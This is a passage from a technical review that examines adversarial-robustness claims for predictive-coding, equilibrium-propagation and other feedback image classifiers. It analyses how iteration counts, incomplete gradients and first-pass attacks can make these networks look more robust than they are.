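|---|---|---|---|
| Nettack | Edges or node features near a chosen node, at test time | 1 to 5 changes in the main test | A substitute model trained on the same data |
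| FGA, a gradient attack | Edges near a chosen node, at test time | 1 to 5 changes | The paper does not state whose gradients |
| Mettack | Edges of the training graph | Up to 25% | Training data only |

The main Nettack score multiplies the accuracy at each of 1 to 5 changes by the number of changes and adds the results, so a perfect network would get 15. On PubMed, the largest of the three citation graphs, the predictive-coding network scored 4.21 and the ordinary network 1.14. On CORA, a smaller graph, the scores were 3.26 and 2.05. The gains are real but start from a very low base, and 3.26 out of 15 is still a weighted average accuracy of only about 22%. The ordinary network's scores came from another paper, not from a matched run.

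The advantage nearly disappeared under the gradient attack. On CORA, the predictive-coding network led by 78.32% to 73.0% after one change, but the two networks were level at about 42% after three changes and about 27% after five. On CiteSeer it still led by 4 points after five changes, but its results varied by more than that between runs. In the poisoning test, with a quarter of CORA's edges altered, it reached 54.27% against 44.16% for the ordinary network, but a graph attention network trained by backpropagation reached 54.78%.

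Nettack built its perturbations on a substitute model trained by the usual method, which probably resembles the ordinary network more than the predictive-coding one. Some of the predictive-coding network's advantage may therefore come from the attack transferring less well to it. An attack using the predictive-coding network's own gradients would show whether this is so, and it would be fairly easy to run because that network needs no iterations at test time.

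### Networks trained by equilibrium propagation

Equilibrium propagation, which Scellier and Bengio introduced in 2017, is closely related to predictive coding. Its networks also settle to a fixed point and learn from local information, but their energy measures how well the activities of connected units agree and contains no explicit prediction errors. Every connection works in both directions with the same weight.

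In the free phase, the trainer clamps the image and lets the network settle. The network then settles twice more, once with the output nudged slightly towards the correct label and once with it nudged slightly away. Each weight changes according to the difference between the two nudged states. The network also has to settle at test time, because its layers influence each other in both directions and a single forward pass does not give the final state.

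Mansingh, Kucer and colleagues (2024), in *How Robust Are Energy-Based Models Trained With Equilibrium Propagation?*, attacked such networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with full knowledge of the weights and exact gradients. This is a stronger test than any of those above. They used 20-step PGD, C&W, and AutoAttack, and also Square Attack, which needs only the network's answers, on 600 images from each dataset. The networks had four convolutional layers. For comparison they trained a similar network by backpropagation, and the same network with adversarial training under an L2 budget of 1.0:

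| Test | Backpropagation | Adversarial training | Equilibrium propagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, clean | 88% | 74% | 88% |
| PGD, L2 budget 0.31 | 31% | 76% | 63% |
| PGD, L2 budget 1.0 | 11% | 52% | 15% |
| Square Attack, 8/255 | 13% | 55% | 47% |
| CIFAR-100, clean | 67% | 56% | 64% |
| AutoAttack, 3/255 | 15% | 51% | 27% |
| AutoAttack, 8/255 | 7% | 26% | 6% |

At small budgets, the equilibrium-propagation network was considerably more robust than the backpropagation network and lost little or no clean accuracy. At larger budgets, this advantage disappeared under the gradient attacks, and the equilibrium-propagation network's accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell to 6% under AutoAttack at 8/255. The abstract's claim of "comparable robustness" to adversarially trained networks relies on averages over all attacks and budgets, including very small ones. On CIFAR-10, these averages are 0.58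 for the equilibrium-propagation network and 0.61 for adversarially trained networks. At the budgets normally used to compare defences, its robustness is comparable to theirs only under Square Attack on CIFAR-10.

The gradients seem to have been useful to the attacker. On CIFAR-100 at 8/255, accuracy was 24% under Square Attack alone and 6% under AutoAttack. If settling had hidden the gradients, the gradient-based attacks in AutoAttack would have added little. Mansingh and colleagues also found that PGD did more damage the longer the network settled, up to about 60 or 70 iterations, where the effect levelled off.

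In the tables, the equilibrium-propagation network's AutoAttack results on CIFAR-10 are identical to its PGD results under a different norm and different budgets. This looks like a copying error, so the comparison above omits the AutoAttack results. The tables also show the adversarially trained network scoring 74% on clean images but 76% to 79% under weak PGD. A working attack should not raise accuracy, so the clean and attacked figures probably come from different conditions.

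Mansingh and colleagues also report that large perturbations made to fool the equilibrium-propagation network changed the images in ways that people can recognise. That would fit a network whose decision boundaries lie closer to meaningful differences between classes. The result is mixed for the defence hypothesis, since feedback would not remove such perturbations.

### Iterative autoencoders

A standard variational autoencoder estimates its hidden variables in one pass through an encoder. An iterative variational autoencoder instead refines its estimate for each image over many updates, as a predictive-coding network does. *Brain-like Variational Inference* (2024) shows that both minimise the same quantity, the variational free energy. Rao and Ballard's model follows from this objective when the prior and the errors are Gaussian and the hidden variables are given a single best value instead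 of a distribution.

This relationship does not establish that iterative autoencoders resist attacks. More updates make the hidden variables fit the given image better, including any adversarial perturbation in it. A robustness claim for such a model would have to state which stage of the inference the attacker differentiated, because an attack on the starting estimate alone would be a first-pass attack, however many updates followed it.

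### How far these networks scale

The small networks and simple datasets in these tests reflect a general limit of the method. In *Towards Scaling Deep Neural Networks with Predictive Coding*, Innocenti (2025) writes that deep predictive-coding networks have remained "practically untrainable", and he describes the central difficulty as getting past about ten layers on datasets the size of ImageNet. He traces part of the problem to the settling process. As a network gets deeper or wider, its energy becomes very steep in some directions and almost flat in others, which slows gradient descent on the activities. In deep networks, the forward-pass signal also tends to vanish or explode. He proposes a different way of scaling the network, called μPC, which allowed stable training of more than 100 layers, but he demonstrated it on simple classification tasks.

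The other obstacle is the amount of computation that training requires. Pinchetti and colleagues count the sequential matrix multiplications needed for each weight update, assuming that all layers can work in parallel. For a network with $L$ layers of weights, backpropagation needs $2L - 1$ and predictive coding needs $2T$, where $T$ is typically about $5L$. With five layers, that is 9 against 50. Current hardware and software do not run the layers in parallel efficiently, so the real gap is wider. They reduced training computation by up to a factor of five by starting each hidden layer from its average settled activity for earlier images of the same class. This method requires the label, so it applies only to training.

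*Vision Hopfield Memory Networks for Image Recognition* (2026) describes predictive coding as still confined to small or specialised problems. It presents an image classifier that is competitive on ImageNet, but the classifier keeps only a simple correction step from predictive coding, which moves each representation part of the way towards a stored pattern. Predify also reached ImageNet by using a classifier trained with backpropagation.

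Low accuracy is the most important limitation for robustness tests, because robust accuracy can hardly exceed clean accuracy. A network that classifies only 22.59% of CIFAR-10 images correctly cannot match adversarially trained models. Networks that must settle at test time also take a lot of computation to attack properly. A 20-step PGD attack on a network that needs 70 iterations to settle requires 1,400 iterations per image, plus a backward pass through each, and a careful evaluation repeats this from many starting points on thousands of images.

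## How robustness depends on the number of inference iterations

A network with feedback can give its answer after any number of iterations, so researchers often plot its accuracy under attack against that number. Accuracy has mostly risen with more iterations, which researchers take as evidence that feedback removes the perturbation. But four different quantities can change along the horizontal axis of these plots.

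### Four counts

- Training iterations: the rounds of feedback that the trainer runs, and passes gradients through, while fitting the weights.
- Test iterations: the rounds that the network runs before it gives its answer.
- Gradient iterations: the rounds that the attacker's gradient passes through. A first-pass attack has none, and a full end-to-end attack has as many as the network runs at test time.
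- Attack steps: the number of times the attacker updates the image.

Suppose that a network's accuracy under a first-pass attack rises from 30% after one test iteration to 40% after five. The feedback may have undone part of the perturbation. But each iteration also moves the output further from the one the attacker differentiated, which weakens the attack, much as attacks on Mądry's network were weaker when their gradients came from a separate copy. A rising curve is therefore weak evidence that feedback improves robustness unless the attacker recomputes the gradient for each number of iterations.

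The main published studies vary different iteration counts. One of them, *Deep Predictive Coding Network for Object Recognition* (Wen, Han and colleagues, 2018), measured only how accuracy on clean, unattacked images changed with the number of iterations.

| Result | Training iterations | Test iterations | Gradient iterations | Attack steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, several CNN-F networks | varied | presumably the same as in training | 0 | 40 |
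| Huang and colleagues, one CNN-F network | 5 | varied | 0 | 40 |
| Choksi and colleagues, success rate of gradient attacks | 0 | varied | not stated | 20 or 100 |
| Alamia and colleagues, median perturbation | 0 | 10 | probably 10 | not stated |
| Wen and colleagues, clean accuracy | varied from 0 to 6 | the same as in training | no attack | no attack |

### CNN-F: more iterations in training and at test

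Huang and colleagues ran both of their iteration experiments on Fashion-MNIST, with networks trained only on clean images. In one, they trained separate networks with different numbers of iterations, and the networks with more iterations resisted 40-step PGD better. This comparison changes the weights as well as the amount of feedback. CNN-F computes its classification and reconstruction losses at every iteration, so a network trained with five iterations is also trained on more loss terms, which might make its filters more robust even without feedback at test time.

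In the other experiment, Huang and colleagues took one network trained with five iterations, kept its weights fixed, and varied only the number of test iterations. The network corrected more of its wrong predictions as the iterations went on, so the feedback itself contributes to the result.

Both experiments used a first-pass attack, so every point on the second experiment's curve comes from essentially the same set of attacked images. The curve measures how far feedback repairs those images. An attacker who knew the network would run five iterations could look for different images.

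The improvements were larger at larger perturbation budgets, which Huang and colleagues take as a sign that feedback is crucial for difficult images. Another explanation is that at a small budget the network still gets most images right before any feedback, so there are few errors to correct.

Their better-known results, from adversarially trained networks, use only one iteration on Fashion-MNIST and two on CIFAR-10, with no curve of robustness against iteration count for either dataset. The CIFAR-10 count is slightly uncertain, because the appendix describes the networks in one comparison as trained with a single iteration, yet one row of that comparison repeats the headline figures, which the main text attributes to two iterations.

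### Predify: the same weights at every iteration

Predify's decoders are trained before any iterations run, so every point on its curves comes from the same weights. Even so, feedback may not explain all of the slight decline in attack success along those curves. Choksi and colleagues gave each image the same target class at every iteration, which suggests that they ran a separate attack against the output at each one. If so, the gradient iterations probably rose together with the test iterations, while the number of attack steps stayed at 20 for BIM. The attacker would then have had to optimise a deeper function at each successive point with no extra steps, which could account for some of the decline.

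Alamia and colleagues unrolled all their networks for the same 10 iterations to guard against this. For the plain network, though, unrolling adds no effective depth. Its feedforward weight is 1 and its other coefficients are 0, so each iteration recomputes every layer from the image and discards the previous result, and the gradient of the final output passes only through the last iteration.

Their networks with error correction but no feedback are a better control, because each iteration depends on the one before and the gradient has to cross all ten. Fooling these networks took about the same perturbation as fooling the plain network. Unrolled depth alone therefore did not make the attack fail, at least in a network with three convolutional layers, which supports Alamia and colleagues' claim that the top-down term caused the gain.

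### A network that worked only at its last iteration

Wen and colleagues' network, PCN, shows that a curve over iterations can be misleading even without an attacker. PCN is a plain stack of six or eight convolutional layers and a classification layer, with feedback connections added between neighbouring layers. An ordinary forward pass sets the starting activity. Each later iteration, which they call a cycle, has two sweeps.

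The first sweep runs from the top down. Layer $l$ receives a prediction $p_l$ from the layer above and moves towards it:

$$r_l \leftarrow \mathrm{ReLU}\big((1-b_l)\,r_l + b_l\,p_l\big)$$

The second runs from the bottom up. Each layer receives the prediction error of the layer below, passed through the feedforward filters $W$:

$$r_l \leftarrow \mathrm{ReLU}\big(r_l + a_l\,W e_{l-1}\big), \qquad e_{l-1} = r_{l-1} - p_{l-1}$$

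The rates $a_l$ and $b_l$ are learned separately for each filter, starting from 1.0 and 0.5. After the last cycle, the top layer's activity goes to the classification layer. Wen and colleagues trained everything, including the feedback weights, by backpropagating the final classification error through all the cycles. The loss has no term for reconstruction error or for classification error at earlier cycles.

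On CIFAR-100, the plain network reached 62.11% accuracy and the version with six cycles about 72.5%. Part of this gain came from extra parameters, because separate feedback weights double the size of the network. A version that reused the forward weights for feedback, which added no parameters, reached 69.44%. On CIFAR-10, the plain network reached 90.61%, the version with separate feedback weights 93.83%, and the version with reused weights 92.26%. Accuracy tended to rise with the number of cycles. Wen and colleagues illustrated why with images that the plain network got wrong and PCN got right. On these, PCN's class probabilities began vague or wrong and sharpened over the cycles.

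That is how one would expect predictive coding to behave. But each point on Wen and colleagues' accuracy curve comes from a different network, tested with the same number of cycles it was trained with, so the curve can't show whether any single network improves as it runs more cycles.

Choksi and colleagues ran tests with the original code and report the results in the appendix to *Predify*. The six-cycle network performed at chance on CIFAR-100 in the early cycles and became accurate only in the last few. Its total reconstruction error grew exponentially over the cycles, although predictive coding should reduce it. They suggest that one reason is that the update sends errors upwards through the forward filters, which is correct only if the feedback weights are the same filters in reverse, and nothing forces separate weights to meet this condition. But the network with shared weights had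 the same problem, so they also suggest that the ReLU functions may prevent a reversed filter from undoing a forward one.

Choksi and colleagues also found that the baseline was weak. Small changes to the learning-rate schedule raised the plain network's accuracy from about 60% to 70%. Adding group normalisation, which rescales a layer's activity within groups of channels, brought it to a mean of 72% over six runs and a best of 73%, level with the recurrent network. The recurrent network did not gain similarly from group normalisation. Choksi and colleagues were proposing a rival design, so they had a motive to look for faults, but their experiments are simple and use public code, and the baseline result is hard to dismiss. Most of PCN's reported advantage on CIFAR-100 seems to have come from comparing it with a poorly tuned baseline.

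One attempted repair was to sum the classification error over all cycles during training. The resulting network performed well at every cycle but essentially stopped improving from one to the next.

A first-pass attack would make a network like PCN look robust whether or not it is. If the output before feedback is at chance, its gradient carries almost no information about how to change the final answer, so the attack would produce something close to a random perturbation. Evaluators should therefore report clean accuracy at every iteration beside any first-pass result. Predify and CNN-F are less exposed to this problem because Predify's first pass is a good classifier and CNN-F's losses cover every iteration.

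### Why more iterations can let more of an attack through

A small linear network makes it possible to calculate what extra iterations do. It is a constructed example and leaves out most of what real networks contain. An image $x$ stays fixed, a layer of activity $r$ starts at zero and predicts the image as $Ur$, and each iteration applies

$$r \leftarrow r + \eta\,\big(U^{T}(x - Ur) - \lambda r\big)$$

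The first term reduces the prediction error and the second pulls the activity towards zero, as a simple prior would. The step size is $\eta$.

Any matrix $U$ can be split into separate directions, each with a singular value $s$, the factor by which $U$ scales activity along that direction when it predicts the image. Patterns that the network has learned to generate easily have a large $s$, and unusual ones a small $s$. Along one direction, the update becomes

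$$r \leftarrow \big(1-\eta(s^2+\lambda)\big)\,r + \eta s x$$

which settles at $r = sx/(s^2+\lambda)$. After $T$ iterations from zero, the activity has covered a fraction $1-(1-\eta(s^2+\lambda))^T$ of the way there. The reconstruction is $s$ times the activity, so the share of the image's component that it reproduces is

$$\Big[1-\big(1-\eta(s^2+\lambda)\big)^T\Big]\,\frac{s^2}{s^2+\lambda}$$

This example uses $\eta = 0.5$ and $\lambda = 0.04$, with one strong direction ($s = 1$) and one weak direction ($s = 0.1$). The clean image has a component of 1 along the strong direction and none along the weak one. A classifier answers "A" when the strong unit is more active than the weak one. The attacker may add only to the weak component, and the last column gives the amount needed to change the answer.

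| Iterations $T$ | Reconstruction, strong | Reconstruction, weak | Activity, strong | Activity per unit of weak input | Perturbation needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.005 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 10 |
| 5 | 0.94 | 0.024 | 0.94 | 0.24 | 3.9 |
| 20 | 0.96 | 0.079 | 0.96 | 0.79 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 0.96 | 0.18 | 0.96 | 1.84 | 0.52 |
| Limit | 0.96 | 0.20 | 0.96 | 2.00 | 0.48 |

In this network the defence is strongest when inference stops early. After five iterations the strong direction has almost settled, while the weak one has covered only 12% of its distance, so further iterations mostly let in more of the attacker's change. The reconstructed image would not show this problem, because it reproduces at most a fifth of the weak component. But reproducing even a little of the weak pattern takes a lot of activity, so the activity of the unit that the classifier reads ends up at twice the size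 of the perturbation.

Stopping early also suppresses detail in the weak directions of clean images, which the classifier may need. The outcome also depends on the starting point. If inference started from a forward pass that inverted $U$ exactly, the weak unit would start at 10 times the perturbation and fall to about 9 times after five iterations and 2.6 times after 100, so more iterations would help. Predify and CNN-F start from a forward pass trained for classification, which could leave a given direction above or below its settled value, so whether extra iterations help them has to be measured.

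One measured result agrees with the table. PGD did more damage to Mansingh and colleagues' equilibrium-propagation networks the longer the networks settled. Longer settling may also have given the attacker better gradients, so the cause is uncertain.

### How fast the iterations settle

The amount of computation or correction per iteration varies between designs, so five iterations of one design can involve much more of either than five of another.

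In Predify, the perturbed image enters the lowest block at every iteration. With the coefficients used in the attack experiments, a block keeps a tenth of its old activity each time. Ignoring error correction, if its neighbours stayed constant, its distance from its settled value would shrink to 10% after one iteration and 1% after two. Later changes must therefore come from blocks changing one another. Top-down information descends one block per iteration, so it takes four iterations to get from the top block to the bottom one in PVGG16 and seven in PEfficientNetB0. It enters each block with a weight of only 0.1, so little of it reaches the bottom block.

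PVGG16 settles more slowly with the coefficients tuned on noise. Its lowest block keeps 75% of its activity at each iteration, so by the same calculation 24% of the initial distance remains after five iterations and about 1% after 15. The first network has nearly settled by the fifth iteration.

CNN-F never returns to the image, so the original features fade instead. With a step size of 0.1, their weight would fall from 0.81 after two updates to 0.59 after five and 0.35 after ten, and would drop below 0.1 at the 22nd. The perturbation in those features fades at the same rate as the evidence for the true class. Both are replaced by activity that the network generated from its own class scores, so the longer it runs, the more the result depends on whether the early scores were right. The adversarially trained networks run for only one or two iterations, so this hardly affects them.

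A network may also fail to settle. The linear example converges only if $\eta(s^2+\lambda)$ is less than 2 in every direction, which here means that every singular value must be below about 1.99. If even one direction exceeds that limit, the activity and the error grow exponentially with the number of iterations. Something similar may have happened in PCN, although its ReLU functions and learned rates make it more complicated.

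When a network stops before settling, its answer still depends on its starting values. Pinchetti and colleagues measured this while training a five-layer predictive-coding network on Fashion-MNIST. With few inference iterations, only the network whose activities started from a forward pass could learn. With 100 iterations, networks started from random values, zeros, or the activity left over from the previous images all reached a similar accuracy. They didn't attack these networks, but the result of an attack on a network that has not settled would also depend on the network's starting values.

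### Averaging the answers

Instead of choosing one stopping point, a network can average its class scores over all the iterations. Huang and colleagues reported both options for CNN-F on CIFAR-10. The variants below differ in the depth to which the feedback reconstructs and in the weight of the loss on clean images:

| CNN-F variant | Answer | Clean accuracy | First-pass PGD | End-to-end PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
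| Block 3, clean weight 0.05 | Last iteration | 78.94% | 46.03% | 60.48% |
| | Average | 79.89% | 45.61% | 67.44% |
| Block 5, clean weight 0.05 | Last iteration | 78.68% | 48.90% | 49.35% |
| | Average | 80.27% | 48.72% | 55.02% |
| Block 5, clean weight 0.5 | Last iteration | 82.14% | 45.98% | 59.16% |
| | Average | 83.15% | 44.60% | 68.76% |

Averaging added 1 to 1.6 points of clean accuracy. It raised accuracy under the end-to-end attack by 6 to 10 points and slightly lowered it under the first-pass attack. The end-to-end gain is not a gain in robustness, because in the last row the first-pass attack reduced accuracy to 44.60% within the same perturbation budget, while the end-to-end attack reduced it only to 68.76%. Averaging seems to have further weakened the end-to-end attack, which was already the weaker of the two.

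Huang and colleagues suggest choosing between the two options according to the attacker. An attacker who can't access the intermediate outputs could attack only the final answer, so a defender might prefer the variant with the highest end-to-end figure. This reasoning fails for a white-box attacker, who can compute the first pass without the defender's help.

### Varying the attacker's iterations separately

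The clearest recent tests of iteration count concern a different kind of defence, which compresses and decompresses an image before classifying it. Compression discards fine detail, which might include the perturbation, and a defender can repeat the cycle any number of times. This defence uses no feedback from the classifier, but here too robustness may depend on the number of iterations.

*Human Aligned Compression for Robust Models* (2025) reports results for repeated compression with JPEG and two learned compressors, ELIC and HiFiC. In one table, accuracy under attack at 8/255 rises from 16.2% after one cycle to 38.5% after seven. In another, it rises from 21.1% after one cycle to 97.8% after ten, close to the 99.4% on unperturbed images. Taken at face value, the second result means that ten cycles remove nearly all of the attack's effect.

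*Keep It Real* (2025) disputes claims that more iterations make a defence more robust. It used a grid in which the columns give the number of iterations in the defence and the rows give the number in the version of the defence that the attacker differentiates. The paper calls the rows "attack iterations", but they correspond to gradient iterations as defined here and are separate from the 10 attack steps of its default PGD. An attack built on a single round of compression defeated the version with many rounds, and robust accuracy seemed to depend on the attacker's number of iterations, not the defender's. For JPEG, the paper concludes that extra rounds mainly make the gradients less useful.

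The results for CRDR, a learned compressor with settings for quality and realism, were more mixed. The strongest defence used several rounds, with low quality and high realism. But the best attack on it used fewer rounds, and attacks that used the same number of rounds as the defence did worse.

An evaluator who always matched the two counts would thus have drawn a rising curve and credited the defence. In the CNN-F results, too, the shorter gradient often gave the stronger attack. The corresponding test for a network with feedback would attack each number of test iterations with several numbers of gradient iterations, including zero, and keep the lowest accuracy for each. Huang and colleagues compared the two extremes at a fixed number of test iterations, and Choksi and colleagues published a single curve per attack and budget. Compression loops and feedback networks differ too much for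 the JPEG result to carry over directly, but it means we can't presume that a rising curve reflects real robustness.

### What the iterations cost

Each iteration takes about as much computation as another pass up and down the network. Wen and colleagues estimate that PCN with $t$ cycles needs roughly $2t$ times the arithmetic of the plain network. For their largest network, that turns 0.68 billion multiply-adds per image into about 8 billion at six cycles. They point out that video could need much less computation, since a network could run one cycle on each frame and carry its activity over, which would only double the plain network's arithmetic.

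A 40-step end-to-end attack on the six-cycle network would run the network 40 times, which takes about as much computation as 480 ordinary forward passes per image, before counting backward passes. A first-pass attack of the same length needs 40. Backpropagation also has to store the activity from every iteration the gradient passes through, so memory use grows in proportion to the number of those iterations. Choksi and colleagues did not train through the iterations, but their corruption tests and adversarial attacks still took around 15 to 20 hours on one graphics processor for PEfficientNetB0, depending on the number of iterations, and three to four times as long for PVGG16.

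Running fewer attack steps saves computation and is often safe. According to *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025), successful attacks often need fewer than 10 steps. But some images withstand thousands of steps before the model misclassifies them, and nobody can tell in advance which ones, so a short attack makes them look robust. The paper proposes detecting when further steps can never succeed and stopping the attack on that image, which often cut the number of steps by a factor of 10 on several ImageNet models without weakening the attack. It also notes that the standard PGD code in Foolbox, the library used for the Predify attacks, runs every step without checking whether an image has already fooled the model. Those unnecessary steps are especially slow for a network that repeats its inference iterations at each attack step.

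## Attacks that differentiate through every iteration

An end-to-end attack needs the gradient of the loss on the network's final output with respect to each pixel. Standard software easily computes this correctly for a feedforward classifier. With feedback, each pixel affects the output through several paths. If the evaluator's code omits one, the software still returns a gradient and the attack still runs, but the gradient is wrong. Accuracy then stays high, and the network looks robust because of a mistake in the test.

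### Computing the gradient

Let $h_t$ be the network's activity after $t$ inference iterations, $x$ the image, $E$ the first forward pass and $F$ one iteration. The unrolled network is

$$h_0 = E(x), \qquad h_{t+1} = F(h_t, x) \quad \text{for } t = 0, \dots, T-1$$

and the classifier reads its answer from $h_T$. Backpropagation starts with the sensitivity of the loss to the final activity, $a_T = \partial L/\partial h_T$, and carries it back one iteration at a time:

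$$a_t = \left(\frac{\partial F}{\partial h_t}\right)^{T} a_{t+1}, \qquad \nabla_x L = \left(\frac{\partial E}{\partial x}\right)^{T} a_0 + \sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\left(\frac{\partial F}{\partial x}\right)^{T} a_{t+1}$$

The first term of the image gradient measures the pixels' influence through the starting activity $h_0$, and the sum measures their direct influence at later iterations. The sum is zero in CNN-F, which doesn't use the image again after encoding it, while all the terms contribute in Predify. A first-pass attack skips the iterations and differentiates the loss evaluated at $h_0$.

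When the stored activity would exceed the memory of a graphics processor, the usual remedy is recomputation, also called gradient checkpointing. For a network that runs 70 iterations, for example, the evaluator can save the activity at every tenth iteration and discard the rest. During the backward pass, the software reruns ten iterations at a time from the nearest saved state, differentiates through them, and discards them. Memory then holds about 17 states instead of 70, but the computation requires one extra forward run. The gradient is exactly the same because the iterations contain no randomness, so the rerun reproduces them.

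A network that has fully settled allows a cheaper method. At a fixed point $h^* = F(h^*, x)$, the path that led there no longer matters, and the derivative is

$$\frac{dh^*}{dx} = \left(I - \frac{\partial F}{\partial h}\right)^{-1}\frac{\partial F}{\partial x}$$

which the evaluator can solve for while storing only one state. For a network that stops early this formula gives the wrong answer, and CNN-F stops after two iterations on CIFAR-10.

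### A feedback path that the gradient leaves out

A small constructed network shows how badly an incomplete gradient can mislead. Its state has two numbers, $h_1$ and $h_2$, which the attacker can change directly. The feedback is $g = (-2h_2,\ 0)$, and each iteration moves the state a tenth of the way towards it, the same kind of update as in CNN-F:

$$h \leftarrow h + 0.1\,(g - h)$$

Each iteration replaces $h_1$ with $0.9h_1 - 0.2h_2$ and $h_2$ with $0.9h_2$. The attacker wants to raise the loss after 10 iterations, which is $h_1 + 0.5h_2$.

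Suppose the evaluator's code treats the feedback as a constant during the backward pass. This can easily happen by accident, for example when a designer switches off gradient tracking for the feedback to save memory. The table gives the gradient of the loss with respect to the starting state for different numbers of iterations.

| Iterations | Gradient for $h_1$ | Gradient for $h_2$, complete | Gradient for $h_2$, feedback held constant |
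|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.05 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 0.73 | −0.12 | 0.36 |
| 5 | 0.59 | −0.36 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 0.35 | −0.60 | 0.17 |

Raising $h_2$ increases the loss directly, but it also lowers $h_1$ a little at every iteration through the feedback. From the third iteration on, the feedback effect is larger, so the incomplete gradient, which omits it, has the wrong sign.

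PGD uses only the signs of the gradient's components. With the complete gradient, (0.35, −0.60), an attack step of size ε raises $h_1$ and lowers $h_2$, which increases the loss by 0.95ε. With the incomplete gradient, (0.35, 0.17), the step raises both, which reduces the loss by 0.25ε and so improves the network's answer. More steps do not help. This network is linear and the gradient is the same everywhere, so PGD stays in the same wrong corner of the perturbation budget.

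A first-pass attack does no better here. Its gradient, (1.00, 0.50) in the row for zero iterations, leads to the same corner. An evaluator who ran both attacks might be reassured by their agreement.

A numerical check reveals the error in seconds. From the state (1, 1), the loss after 10 iterations is −0.252. Raising $h_2$ to 1.01 changes the loss to −0.258, a slope of −0.60, but the faulty code returns 0.17.

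### Switches, long chains and second derivatives

Even when no path is missing from the code, three features of these designs can make the gradient unhelpful.

CNN-F's activation functions depend on the sign of the feedback. If a unit has a forward activity of 0.5 and a feedback of 0.01, the signs match and the unit passes on 0.5. If an attacker could push the feedback down to −0.01, the unit would pass on nothing, at least in the version of the function that the proof uses. But the derivative with respect to the feedback is zero at both values, because the output changes only when the feedback crosses zero. Backpropagation therefore misses the effect of changing the feedback's sign. The gradient still includes some of the feedback's influence, because the generated values also change the features through ordinary arithmetic.

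*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) proposed a way round such functions called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the real function in the forward pass and uses the derivative of a similar smooth function in the backward pass. For the unit above, the substitute could be a logistic curve that depends on the product of forward activity and feedback. With a steepness of 10, the slope with respect to the feedback is about 0.62 when the feedback is 0.01 and about 0.02 when it is 1, so the gradient now reflects switches that are close to flipping. A very steep curve brings back the original problem, and a very shallow one gives the gradient of a different network.

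Numerical checking with a tiny step does not catch this problem, because the true derivative of a switch is zero almost everywhere and the numerical estimate is almost always zero too. The evaluator has to repeat the comparison with steps about as large as the attack's, which flip some switches.

The second difficulty is the length of the chain. Sensitivity that shrinks by a factor of 0.9 at each iteration falls to about 0.00003 of its original size after 100 iterations. This alone does little harm to PGD that steps by the gradient's sign, until rounding errors swamp the gradient. Growth is worse, because if a small change in the activity grows by half at every iteration, it is more than 3,000 times larger after 20 iterations, and the loss becomes so jagged that the gradient is accurate only over distances much smaller than an attack step.

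Predify adds a third complication, because the error-correction term in its update is itself a gradient. For a linear decoder $D$ that reconstructs a lower block with $K$ elements, this term is proportional to

$$\nabla \epsilon = \frac{2}{K}\,D^{T}(De - x)$$

where $e$ is the block's activity and $x$ the activity below it (the image, for the lowest block). To follow a perturbation through this term, the attacker needs its derivatives, $-\frac{2}{K}D^T$ with respect to $x$ and $\frac{2}{K}D^TD$ with respect to $e$. These are second derivatives of the reconstruction error. PyTorch, the software library that Predify uses, can compute them, but only if the programmer asks. By default, a gradient computed during the forward pass comes back as a plain number, cut off from everything that produced it, and a later backward pass treats it as a constant.

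### Why a weaker end-to-end attack is a warning

Huang and colleagues ran both kinds of PGD on their adversarially trained networks, along with SPSA and the transfer attack from the plain CNN, neither of which depends on CNN-F's own gradients. These are the results on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with feedback down to either the fifth or the third block:

| Network and answer | First-pass PGD | End-to-end PGD | First-pass SPSA | End-to-end SPSA | Transfer |
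|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain CNN | 42.31% | same | 66.61% | same | – |
| CNN-F, block 5, last iteration | 48.90% | 49.35% | 68.75% | 51.46% | 66.19% |
| CNN-F, block 5, average | 48.72% | 55.02% | 71.56% | 58.83% | 67.09% |
| CNN-F, block 3, last iteration | 46.03% | 60.48% | 68.43% | 64.14% | 65.01% |
| CNN-F, block 3, average | 45.61% | 67.44% | 68.75% | 70.15% | 64.85% |

First-pass PGD did more damage than end-to-end PGD in every CNN-F variant tested on CIFAR-10. The end-to-end attack should do at least as much damage, because it can use any perturbation the first-pass attack finds and it directly raises the loss on the final output. It must therefore have missed perturbations that exist. For the averaged block-3 network, it missed one on at least 21% of the test images. A correct search could start from the first-pass result and improve it, so it would never do worse.

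In describing their smaller Fashion-MNIST networks, Huang and colleagues recognised the problem and gave two reasons for it. AdaReLU and AdaPool are not differentiable, so the attack has to approximate their gradients, and the unrolled network is several times deeper than the original. They said they used BPDA but did not describe the smooth substitute in their account of the attack. They treated the first-pass attack as the main test because, they said, it avoids obfuscated gradients.

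The other two attacks also suggest that the end-to-end gradient was poor. With feedback to block 3 and the averaged answer, the transfer attack reduced accuracy to 64.85%, compared with 67.44% for end-to-end PGD, although it used no information about CNN-F's weights. With feedback to block 5, SPSA did far more damage end to end than on the first pass, whereas PGD did more damage on the first pass. An attack on the final answer can therefore find perturbations that the same attack on the first pass misses, and end-to-end PGD should have been able to find them too.

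## What stronger attacks did to other iterative defences

Independent researchers have re-attacked very few networks with feedback, so the nearest evidence comes from defences that share a component with them, such as a loop that reconstructs the input, an optimisation that runs for every test image, or activity that settles to a fixed point. The record of such defences is poor. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine ICLR 2018 defences that claimed white-box security without a formal guarantee, and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients. Some benefits did survive stronger attacks.

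### Searching a generator for a clean image

Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018), in *Defense-GAN*, placed a generator in front of an ordinary classifier. A generator $G$ is a network that turns a short list of numbers $z$, the latent code, into an image. Theirs learned from clean images only. For each test image $x$, Defense-GAN searches for the code whose image comes closest:

$$z^* = \arg\min_z \lVert G(z) - x \rVert_2^2$$

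Defense-GAN searches for a code $z^*$ whose generated image $G(z^*)$ is close to the input $x$, taking 200 gradient steps from each of 10 random starting codes. The classifier receives only $G(z^*)$. If the generator can produce only images like its training data, the search should remove the perturbation.

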